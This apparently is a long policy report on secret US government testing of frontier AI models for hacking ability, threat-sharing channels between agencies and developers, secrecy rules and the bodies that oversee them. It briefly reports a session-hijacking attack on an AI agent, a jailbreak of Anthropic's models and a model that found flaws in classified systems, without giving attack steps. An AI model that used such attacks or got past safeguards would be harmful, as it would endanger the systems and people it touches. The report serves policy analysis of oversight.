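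The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government does not have to say who has joined or what the tests found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company submitted GPT-6 Astra. Before the framework existed, the government had worked with OpenAI ahead of the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google had given the government early access to a cyber model, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Members of Trump's AI task force discussed the pre-release tests at their November meeting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The programme is therefore probably still running.

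Participation is voluntary, but companies may come to feel they have no choice. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". A bank choosing between two models may well prefer the one the government has examined.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

Trusted partners can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get a similar one. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

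The developers used to choose these early users themselves. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations in 15 countries by late May, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate who got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases.

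The order says that developers and government choose partners together, but there are no public criteria. In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, publish criteria based on what a partner does. A water company that was turned away could then see which requirement it had not met.

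### What a bare designation leaves out

Suppose the benchmark has 40 hacking tasks and the threshold is 25. A developer's model completes 27, and the NSA director designates the model. In three of those 27 tasks, the testers had accidentally left a password in a file the model could read. Without those three tasks, the model would have scored 24, below the threshold.

The developer's engineers might notice a mistake within an hour of opening the logs, but they have nothing to check if the NSA tells them only that the model is covered.

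Mistakes can also make a model look weaker than it is. The testers may give it too little time or the wrong software tools, so that it completes 20 tasks when its developer could have got it to complete 30. The result would falsely reassure both the developer and the government. The NSA therefore has its own reasons to let the people who built the model review how it was tested.

Defenders also want a model that is good at finding flaws, so a score above the threshold isn't in itself a defect. The developer has to decide whether to block some requests, restrict who may use the model or postpone its release. If it knew that the model's most dangerous successes were attacks on the controllers in power stations, it could block help with those and still allow ordinary bug-hunting. A developer told only that the model is covered may block most security work, including that of honest defenders,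 or block the wrong things.

The timetable makes this harder. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This helps the testers, because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get, but the developer learns of problems when changes are most expensive. If the tests take 20 of the 30 days, its engineers have 10 left. Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to the model during the review. Nolan took this to include the developer's own staff, who would need access to reproduce a finding or test a fix.

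Anthropic faced a milder form of this problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic turned both off for all customers to comply. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the government's security concern did not justify the order. The order came through export controls rather than section 3, and Anthropic knew enough about the concern to disagree with it. A developer that received only a secret score would struggle to make even that argument.

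A developer could seek a second opinion abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute regularly tests American models before release. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US tests were complete, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1. If the British tests come only after the American ones, they will often be too late to help a developer contest a designation.

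### Why keep the tests secret at all

The best reason for secrecy is that a realistic hacking test may contain real secrets. If the NSA tests a model against a flaw it uses to spy on a foreign government, anyone who reads the test learns about the flaw. A task modelled on a military network could show an attacker how that network is arranged. The results may be sensitive too, because a list of the attacks a model can carry out shows what a thief would gain by stealing it. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that gathering such details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

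Secrecy also stops developers from training a model on the test questions or training it to do badly on them. But that does not require classification, since universities and companies keep test questions private without it.

Reed Albergotti argued in his Semafor column, *View*, that the government has little to hide so far, since the private sector knows more about AI safety. He thinks the reviews mainly give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. If he is right, the tests may never have been meant to help developers make their models safer, and the agencies may see little reason to explain the results.

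### What developers learned from earlier tests

CAISI signed its first two voluntary testing agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 it found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick on the model itself could take control of a session about half the time. CAISI gave OpenAI the details, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

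OpenAI's engineers could move that fast because they knew exactly what to repair. A software flaw is also easier to fix than a general hacking ability, which is spread throughout a model and can't be patched in a day.

CAISI's agreements of May 2026 also allow classified testing. Edwards reported that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. Public accounts of the agreements do not specify how much a developer is told about a classified test.

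The tests most like the NSA's are those run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons. Since February 2024 it has tested Anthropic's Claude models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic could not easily do this alone, because the government has long held that information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A correct answer from Claude might therefore be classified, even though a company's own records normally are not.

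In its May 2025 safety report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that it does not publish the NNSA's findings and that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. After about a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about power stations, medicine or policy. It left out classified information so that it could share the list with Anthropic's technical staff. In August 2025, Anthropic said its staff had used the list to build a filter that sorted conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

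So an agency can keep its tests secret and still tell a developer enough to build a safeguard. However, the 96% is Anthropic's own figure and comes from invented conversations. The NNSA also had a year, while the NSA may have 30 days. Few honest users need help with bomb design, so a nuclear filter can be strict without blocking many of them. But a thief and the bank itself might use identical words to ask for help finding a hole in the bank's software, which would make the NSA's list of signs much harder to write.

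### Clearing engineers, releasing summaries or rebuilding the tests

The agencies have three main ways to tell a developer more. The table applies them to the model that completed 27 of 40 tasks.

| Method | What the developer learns | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff see the full results | Every task and log, including the stray password | A few people | They cannot explain the problem to uncleared colleagues |
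| The NSA releases a summary | The score, the kinds of attack that worked and how much human help the model had | The whole safety team | The developer has to trust that the test was sound |
| The agencies rebuild the test without secrets | How the model does on similar tasks that the developer can run itself | Any developer that receives the test | The new tasks may not measure the same ability |

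Only **cleared staff** could properly dispute the result, because no one else at the developer would see that three successes came from the testers' mistake. But a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average and the access period lasts 30 days at most, so the developer must have the right people cleared before it submits the model. They must also understand how models behave in tests, which a head of security may not. The NSA would be showing hacking methods to employees who may later work for a rival company.

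**A summary** is easier to provide, and much of the nuclear work depended on one. It would be most useful if it gave the margin above the threshold, the types of target, whether the safeguards were on, and how confident the testers were. In June, Anthropic and the White House were drafting a shared scale for cases where a user gets past a model's safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, citing Politico. The scale would score how far the user got, which abilities became available, and whether there were real effects. The NSA could borrow its terms, and a summary written in them would reveal little about how the agency hacks.

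**Rebuilding the tests** takes the most work. Testers would replace each secret flaw with a public one of similar difficulty, and each real network with an invented one. They would then run both versions on, say, ten models. If the same models scored above the threshold on both versions, any developer, even a start-up with no cleared staff, could use the unclassified version during training and learn months in advance that a model was likely to be covered. Agencies would have to keep the tasks private, to keep them out of training data, and repeat the comparison as models improved.

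CAISI would be the natural place to build such tests, but it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the November Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The centre, which the administration has since renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In May, Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that it lacked the staff and computing power of the companies whose models it tests (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

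The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors instead, because the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models exceed it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint them from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already have secure buildings and technical staff. These centres do not depend on developers for money, so they have no stake in getting a model through. But they already work for the agencies, which the proposal counts in their favour, and a developer might wonder how readily they would tell the NSA that it was wrong.

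The NSA should give the developer at least a summary for every designated model, because providing one is little burden and the developer can do almost nothing without it. The rebuilt tests would help small developers most. Large developers could keep two or three cleared engineers for the rarer cases when they think the NSA has made a mistake.

### Senator Warner and the Mythos test

The public learns even less than developers do. On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

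The remark spread online as a report that Mythos had attacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, later explained that people were quoting it out of context, according to IBTimes UK. Warner had been describing an authorized exercise on government networks, and he mentioned it to argue for faster testing of new models. On 23 June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, a much weaker claim than that it had broken into them. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

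Warner is well placed to know, and he had no obvious reason to invent the story. But he was repeating in one sentence what a general had told him in private, and he did not say how many systems the testers tried, whether Mythos started from outside or with a user's password, or how much people helped it.

More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives signed a letter opposing the June order on Anthropic's models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were not responding to Warner, and both claims could be true. If many tools could have broken into those networks, the exercise mostly revealed poor defences.

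A comparison with human testers would help to settle this, because people can also break into systems quickly. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that a two-person team had got into a US weapon system within an hour and taken full control of it within a day. Warner's account is alarming news about AI if the NSA's own hackers usually need weeks to break into the networks that Mythos entered in hours, but it is mainly a reason to fix the networks if those hackers need only an afternoon.

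The NSA has good reason to keep the details secret until it has fixed the flaws. After that, it could publish how many systems it tested, what access Mythos had at the start, and how long human testers and an older model took on the same networks. An attacker couldn't learn where to look from any of this. Until the NSA releases such information, people will keep citing the exercise as evidence for stricter testing of AI models, and nobody without a clearance will be able to check whether it supports that conclusion.

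## Keeping a secret channel answerable to the public

A classified channel could keep more facts about AI safety from the public, which already can't see the results of the NSA's tests of Mythos. It could also protect the public by letting agencies give developers warnings they would otherwise withhold. Whether the public gains or loses depends on who would have learned each fact without the channel.

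| Information | Without a channel | With a channel | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret warnings about attackers | Stay inside the agencies | Reach a few company staff | Better protection, and no loss of knowledge |
| A developer's safety findings about its own models | Often published | May go to an agency instead | Customers and researchers know less |
| Reports of incidents | Go to victims, state officials or the press | May stop at the agency | Other possible victims may not hear |
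| Government test results | CAISI published some until June 2026 | Mostly classified | Outsiders cannot check the tests |
| Government files on the companies | Open to requests, with exceptions | Mostly closed | Reporters find out less |
| What staff know | Limited by agreements with their employer | Also limited by secrecy law, for life | Fewer informed critics |

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but not from companies. Agencies may withhold classified material and confidential business information, and a 1959 law also lets the NSA refuse to disclose almost anything about its activities. A developer's safety report is therefore harder to obtain from the NSA than from CAISI, even if neither agency has classified it.

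Supporters of a channel can argue that the alternative to a secret warning is usually no warning. If the NSA had to publish everything it told OpenAI, it would tell OpenAI less. People are safer if a company stops a theft, whether or not they hear about it.

Opponents can argue that a channel also changes what companies do with information that was never secret. A developer worried about lawsuits would rather tell a discreet official about a dangerous model than tell its customers, and could later say it had informed the government. The official would then also have a reason to keep quiet, because publicity would reveal that the government had known.

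A channel could largely satisfy both supporters and opponents if companies stayed free to publish whatever they had found out themselves, because the supporters' argument is about the government's secrets and the opponents' is about the companies' own facts.

### The unpublished rules of August 2026

The White House went through its testing framework with AI companies on 4 August 2026. The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in Defense One that officials and companies were working on "secret safety measures". The framework is the best documented of these measures. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was expected to cover confidentiality, insider risks and nondisclosure. It may therefore limit what a developer's staff can say about the tests.

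The framework is unclassified, so secrecy law does not prevent the White House from publishing it. Forlini reported that it was unclear whether officials were withholding it to protect national security, to avoid comments from outside experts or for some other reason. Officials told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

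People who disagree about how much to regulate AI criticised the decision. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". From Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* drew a comparison with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim objected that the public could not judge the benchmarks or see who was shaping the framework.

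Semafor's Reed Albergotti pointed out that the government does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. The comparison is only partly fair, since a published hacking test, unlike a crash test, might help an attacker. But the government could publish who runs the tests, how a company can object, and what happens to the results, without revealing the test questions.

The day before the meeting, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials a letter warning about decisions that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Their main example was the June order restricting two Anthropic models. The government cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and settled the matter privately with Anthropic over 18 days.

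The senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could appeal. They also asked how the administration keeps records of the changes it asks companies to make to their models, including informal requests. An official who makes such a request by telephone may leave no document for anyone to obtain later. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The framework was still unpublished when that deadline passed.

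In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. CAISI was expected to keep testing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let it publish again, noting that it had publicly compared Chinese and American models and reported security flaws (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

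In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had also removed documents about its testing agreements, and why the White House had ousted two of its leaders. By November, officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That could keep more records from the public, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover White House offices whose only job is to advise the president.

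None of this shows that threat sharing has made companies or agencies more secretive. Officials withheld the framework and stopped CAISI's reports by ordinary instruction, without a classified channel. But the same officials would be among those deciding what the public learns about such a channel.

### What a lawsuit got out of the Pentagon

The most detailed public records of dealings between developers and the national security agencies came from a lawsuit that The Intercept, a news site, brought under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes the more than 400 pages the site obtained. They cover contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments. Many pages are heavily redacted.

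The contracts are mainly for developing military AI, but parts of them resemble a channel. All four have an "information sharing" provision for sending data in both directions. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies also agreed to "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of their own future models. The stated purpose is to help the Pentagon avoid surprises.

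Hospitals, banks and state officials might want those forecasts too. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objects for a different reason: companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. She would prefer independent assessments. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* raises a similar concern about industry's growing role in testing and overseeing the technology it sells. The Pentagon could reply that nobody knows an unreleased model better than its developer. That is a good reason to ask the developer for a forecast, but not to rely on it alone.

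The records also show that a successful lawsuit can leave a contract's final terms unclear. One version of OpenAI's contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely refuse military requests. OpenAI told The Intercept that this version was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

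A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. The lawyer later said it was not the final version and promised the correct one without giving a date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's later contract, signed on 27 February 2026 for use on classified networks, has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* claims that the deal has stronger safeguards than earlier agreements. An outsider can't check that claim against the redacted text, or tell whether the Pentagon got what it wanted through different wording. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, was still waiting in September for the other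 companies' equivalent contracts.

Other requests have produced less. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions* reported that an Air Force laboratory answered a request about a generative AI test with whole pages blacked out. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reported that the Pentagon had deleted public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, and that an official cited national security exceptions in the procurement rules.

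A reporter would probably learn even less about a threat-sharing partnership. It may involve no purchase and so no contract, and the NSA would hold most of its records.

### What cleared staff may say

Staff at AI developers already have a duty to keep their employers' secrets. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. It dropped the practice after press reports.

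People who receive a clearance promise the government lifelong secrecy about classified information. Those with access to compartmented intelligence also agree to submit writing on related subjects for official review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

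Suppose that in March the NSA tells a developer's head of security, who holds a clearance, that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit someone with access to the model weights. She asks the executives to restrict access. They refuse because it would delay a launch, and she resigns in May.

Under secrecy law, she can say publicly that too many people can access the weights, because she knew that from her ordinary work, but she can't say that the NSA warned the company. If she wants to write that the company "ignored a serious warning", she should submit the sentence for review. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, but the review could easily continue past the launch. She might decide to say nothing, while an uncleared colleague could speak as freely as the former OpenAI employees who described lax controls to reporters.

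Whistleblowers with classified information have lawful ways to report concerns, but these were designed for people who work for the government. Under a 1998 law, employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible. If so, the agency head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

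The head of security may not be covered if her company receives warnings under a voluntary partnership without a contract, because she may not count as a contractor's employee. The laws against retaliation might not protect her for the same reason. Her complaint that a company ignored a warning may also not qualify as an urgent concern, which has to be about intelligence activities, such as an agency using the channel to read Americans' conversations without legal authority.

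California's SB 53 comes closer. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. She could take the unclassified part of her report to any of them, but for the classified part she would need a federal official with the right clearance and a need to know.

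The agencies could fix much of this in their agreements with companies. An agreement could name an inspector general who will take reports of misconduct by the agency or the company from any cleared employee, with or without a contract. It could also require the company to tell its staff about this route when they get their clearances.

### Whether classification can excuse a company from state law

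SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe the kind of information they redacted and explain why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

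So a company could cite classification as a reason to withhold information, and sometimes it would have no choice. Suppose its own testers find in April that a new model can break into a power utility's control systems, and a secret NSA test confirms this in May. The company must leave out the NSA's result, but secrecy law doesn't stop it from publishing its own April finding.

The company might still claim that publishing the April finding would endanger national security. California lets the company make that judgement first, and a state lawyer would have to see the material to challenge it. SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between the company and a federal body. If an NSA contract required the company to keep all findings about hacking confidential, the company's lawyers could argue that the contract overrides the state's requirement. A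 contract that expressly allowed the disclosures required by state law would remove this argument.

The public has less information about incidents to lose than it may seem, because California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which is to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The office may instead accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. If the Super Intelligence Force's proposed national standards became such a rule, companies might send their reports to the federal government rather than to California.

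New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It also lets developers withhold information that federal law protects, so it leaves much the same gap as California's law.

Federal securities rules handle the conflict more carefully. Listed companies, including Anthropic since November, must normally disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. They can delay this if the Attorney General finds in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and each extension requires a new finding. State laws could copy this rule, so that a named official rather than the company decides when national security justifies a delay.

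Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Someone who lawfully holds classified information can challenge its classification, and the agency is supposed to answer within 60 days. A cleared engineer could challenge an official's decision to classify information to spare a company embarrassment, but she would be challenging the agency that her access depends on.

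### The overseers and what each can see

NSPM-11 leaves accountability for AI largely with agency heads and military commanders. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this can work only if those officials respect institutional checks, and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the administration has gutted agencies and is susceptible to outside interests. These concerns make overseers outside the chain of command more important.

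**The intelligence committees** of the House and Senate have the broadest view. The law requires the president to keep them fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, and their members and cleared staff can read the secret reports. But the committees have small staffs and many programmes to watch, and they can tell the public little of what they learn. When a member speaks publicly, as Senator Mark Warner did about Mythos, outsiders may be unable to check the remark.

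Warner is the vice chair of the Senate committee, yet he has had to ask for basic information in public letters. In March 2026 he and five colleagues asked six AI companies about the rules for the Pentagon's use of their models (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026). He also signed the August letter asking which agencies were responsible for what (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). He may have wanted answers he could discuss openly, or the private briefings may have been poor.

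Congress as a whole has been passive. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported in September that House Speaker Mike Johnson had promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The Democrats' victories in the November midterms may bring more hearings in 2027.

**Inspectors general** can examine a single programme more closely. Those for the NSA, the Pentagon and the intelligence community as a whole can read classified files, interview officials and report to Congress. They could check, for example, whether the NSA had used a developer's threat reports in a contract dispute. But the defence secretary can stop some investigations on national security grounds, and must then tell Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.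 A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Their successors know that they could lose their jobs over a critical report.

**The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board** is an independent federal agency whose members have security clearances. It published the most useful independent account of Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum. Even a full board might struggle to examine a channel for AI threats, because its founding law covers efforts to protect the country from terrorism. Congress would have to add espionage and AI to the board's remit.

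**Courts** can be a strong check when someone knows they have been harmed. In late August 2026, a federal judge overturned the Pentagon's supply-chain label on Anthropic, The Intercept reported. But a customer who never learns that an agency has her conversations cannot sue. In freedom-of-information cases, judges can read disputed documents in private, but they usually defer to officials on what would harm national security.

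Judges sometimes require some openness from bodies that work on secret subjects. *Transparency for Military AI* describes a ruling that the National Security Commission on AI, a government advisory group, had to answer freedom-of-information requests. A similar case might require a new task force to release some records, but it would not make the agencies release secrets.

The Government Accountability Office can audit intelligence programmes for Congress, although the agencies have long resisted giving it full access. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for private auditors, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A private auditor without a clearance could discover that a company had given too many people access to its model weights, but not that the NSA had already warned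 the company.

### The companies left outside

A channel with a few large developers could give them an advantage unrelated to the quality of their models. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the testing framework could have this effect, because customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. She also notes the opposite view, that companies outside the framework face fewer obstacles and may catch up sooner.

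CISA made the mistake of setting up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 without publishing clear criteria for membership. Its first members were mostly large firms such as Microsoft, Google Cloud and AT&T, and CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recounts this history and warns that without published rules, officials may choose partners based on existing relationships.

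There are good reasons to keep a channel small. Each additional person is another possible leak, and a foreign intelligence service could create a start-up to join. The agencies have few people to spare, and the largest developers hold the models that a thief would most like to steal.

But these reasons don't apply equally to every warning. A developer that plans to publish its weights has little to fear from someone copying them, but it needs to know if a foreign service has tampered with its training data, because the tampering could affect everyone who downloads the model. A start-up with no cleared staff could still use a tear line listing suspicious servers.

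Foreign developers are harder to include. A warning for the French company Mistral would probably have to go through the French government, which might have its own reasons to withhold it. Yet Americans use foreign models too, and would be exposed if a hostile state sabotaged one.

The five senators also argue that buyers who cannot predict Washington's decisions may turn to Chinese models. They say one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic, but their letter doesn't show that the order caused the rise. Unpublished rules would still give a cautious foreign buyer a reason to keep a second supplier.

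OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same contract terms to every American developer. The NSA could do the same for threat sharing by publishing a standard agreement and the conditions for joining. Those conditions could include having staff able to act on a warning and a model that foreign states would want to steal. A company that met the conditions but was turned down could then ask the agency why.

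### Testing the safeguards

**Published rules** would reveal little that is secret, since people already assume that the NSA talks to OpenAI. The rules could state which kinds of information may pass in each direction, which other agencies may receive it and what companies may still publish. In 2017 the White House published its procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws or keep them for spying, without naming any flaw. EPIC notes that President Biden's AI memorandum also came with a public framework that banned certain uses.

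The most useful rule would keep a company's own findings unclassified after it shares them through the channel. The company could still choose not to disclose them publicly, but it could no longer give the channel as the reason.

Yearly counts of the reports and warnings sent through the channel could show whether it was serving its stated purpose. If companies sent the agencies 400 reports in a year and received two warnings, the public would have reason to ask whether the channel was helping the agencies more than the companies. Because a single warning to one of three participants might be easy to identify, the agencies could publish ranges instead of exact numbers.

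Counts can also mislead if they omit what was withheld. In its first public figures on software flaws, the government said that it had disclosed 39 in 2023 but did not say how many it had kept secret. A count for the channel should include the warnings that agencies considered but withheld. The agencies would probably resist publishing that figure, and it may have to go only to the intelligence committees, in private.

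**Mandatory review for release** would deal with secrets that no longer need protection. A 2015 law requires the government to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and publish as much of them as it can. An agency could similarly review each warning 180 days after giving it and publish the unclassified part, unless a named official gave a signed reason for waiting. The reviewers would still work for the agency that wanted the warning kept secret. A warning from a human source might have to stay secret for decades, but most technical indicators go out of date quickly.

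**Independent overseers with security clearances** are the only safeguard that could examine the secrets themselves. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres check the NSA's model tests, at an estimated cost of $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The centres would report a model as above the threshold, below it or undetermined, and the NSA director would still decide.

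A channel would need a smaller group, perhaps five or six cleared people who could read a sample of the exchanges and interview company staff. The research centres would be a questionable place to put this group, because the centres must fully disclose their activities to the agencies that sponsor them. An office that reported to Congress would be better placed to criticise the NSA. Its head should have a fixed term and be removable only for misconduct, though recent dismissals show that such protection may not hold.

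**An expiry date** would force Congress to review the evidence before renewing the channel. Congress has to renew Section 702 every few years, and those deadlines have led to public debate and some new limits on searches for Americans' messages. The repeated short extensions of the 2015 cyber law show the danger of setting the date too soon. A term of about four years would give the channel time to build a record. If Congress missed the deadline, the agencies should be able to finish warnings about attacks already under way but not start new exchanges.

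## Judging whether a channel works

Congress needs a record of what a channel has achieved to decide sensibly whether to renew or close it. US agencies have exchanged threat information with banks, power companies and defence contractors since the late 1990s. Auditors have examined these programmes many times, but they mostly checked whether agencies had followed the rules and rarely whether a warning had stopped an attack.

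### Why the audits seem to disagree

Seven inspectors general jointly reviewed how agencies shared cyber threat information in 2023 and 2024. Their *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2025) found that agencies had shared it in a "timely and adequate manner", except for the Commerce Department, which shared only when it had to. The report made no recommendations. The Energy Department's inspector general likewise found that the department had done what the 2015 sharing law required.

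The people who send and receive the warnings were less satisfied. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) drew on interviews with 14 agencies and seven outside bodies, including the electricity ISAC. Thirteen of the 21 complained about limits on sharing classified or sensitive information, ten about late warnings, and nine about warnings that nobody could act on. One industry council said the FBI did not tell it about October 2021 attacks on election officials until March 2022.

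Both findings can be true because the legal standard for timeliness is low. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) gives the legal definition of timely as "shared in an automated manner, in real-time or as quickly as operationally practical". If an agency's review process takes five months, a warning that takes five months may meet that definition, which does not depend on whether the attacker had already finished.

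The complaints also date back to at least 2010, when Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* reported on a survey of 56 industry representatives. Only 27% said the government was giving them timely and usable threat information to a great or moderate extent. Representatives also complained about a lack of clearances, of secure ways to share secrets and of a single government source.

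In 2023 GAO recommended that the National Cyber Director measure the results of eight government projects meant to improve information sharing. The Director's office agreed that the projects lacked such measures but rejected the recommendation. It later described plans to add them, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### Banks

Banks founded the financial sector's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) in 1999, and it now has thousands of member firms. Inspectors general audit government agencies, not private bodies like the ISAC, so their reports show what the Treasury sent to the financial sector but not how much the ISAC's members benefited.

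In 2023 and 2024 the Treasury office that works with the sector sent out 118 products, about five a month. They included 61 circulars, 27 notices listing technical indicators and 11 longer reports. The office's analysts rewrite intelligence at an unclassified level, and the Treasury's intelligence staff check the result before it goes out. The office also holds a monthly unclassified briefing.

Over two years, the Treasury shared no classified information but nominated 308 people for security clearances, which they may have needed for briefings by other agencies. The auditors counted the nominations but did not report what jobs these people did or whether they ever received useful classified information. The auditors found the Treasury's sharing adequate after reviewing its procedures and questioning its offices, so their finding does not show what banks thought of the sharing.

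A closer precedent for AI is the smaller centre that eight of the largest US banks set up in 2016 to work with the government on threats to the whole financial system. Large energy companies later joined it. A few companies whose failure would hurt everyone may need more detailed discussions than are possible in an ISAC with thousands of members.

### Power companies

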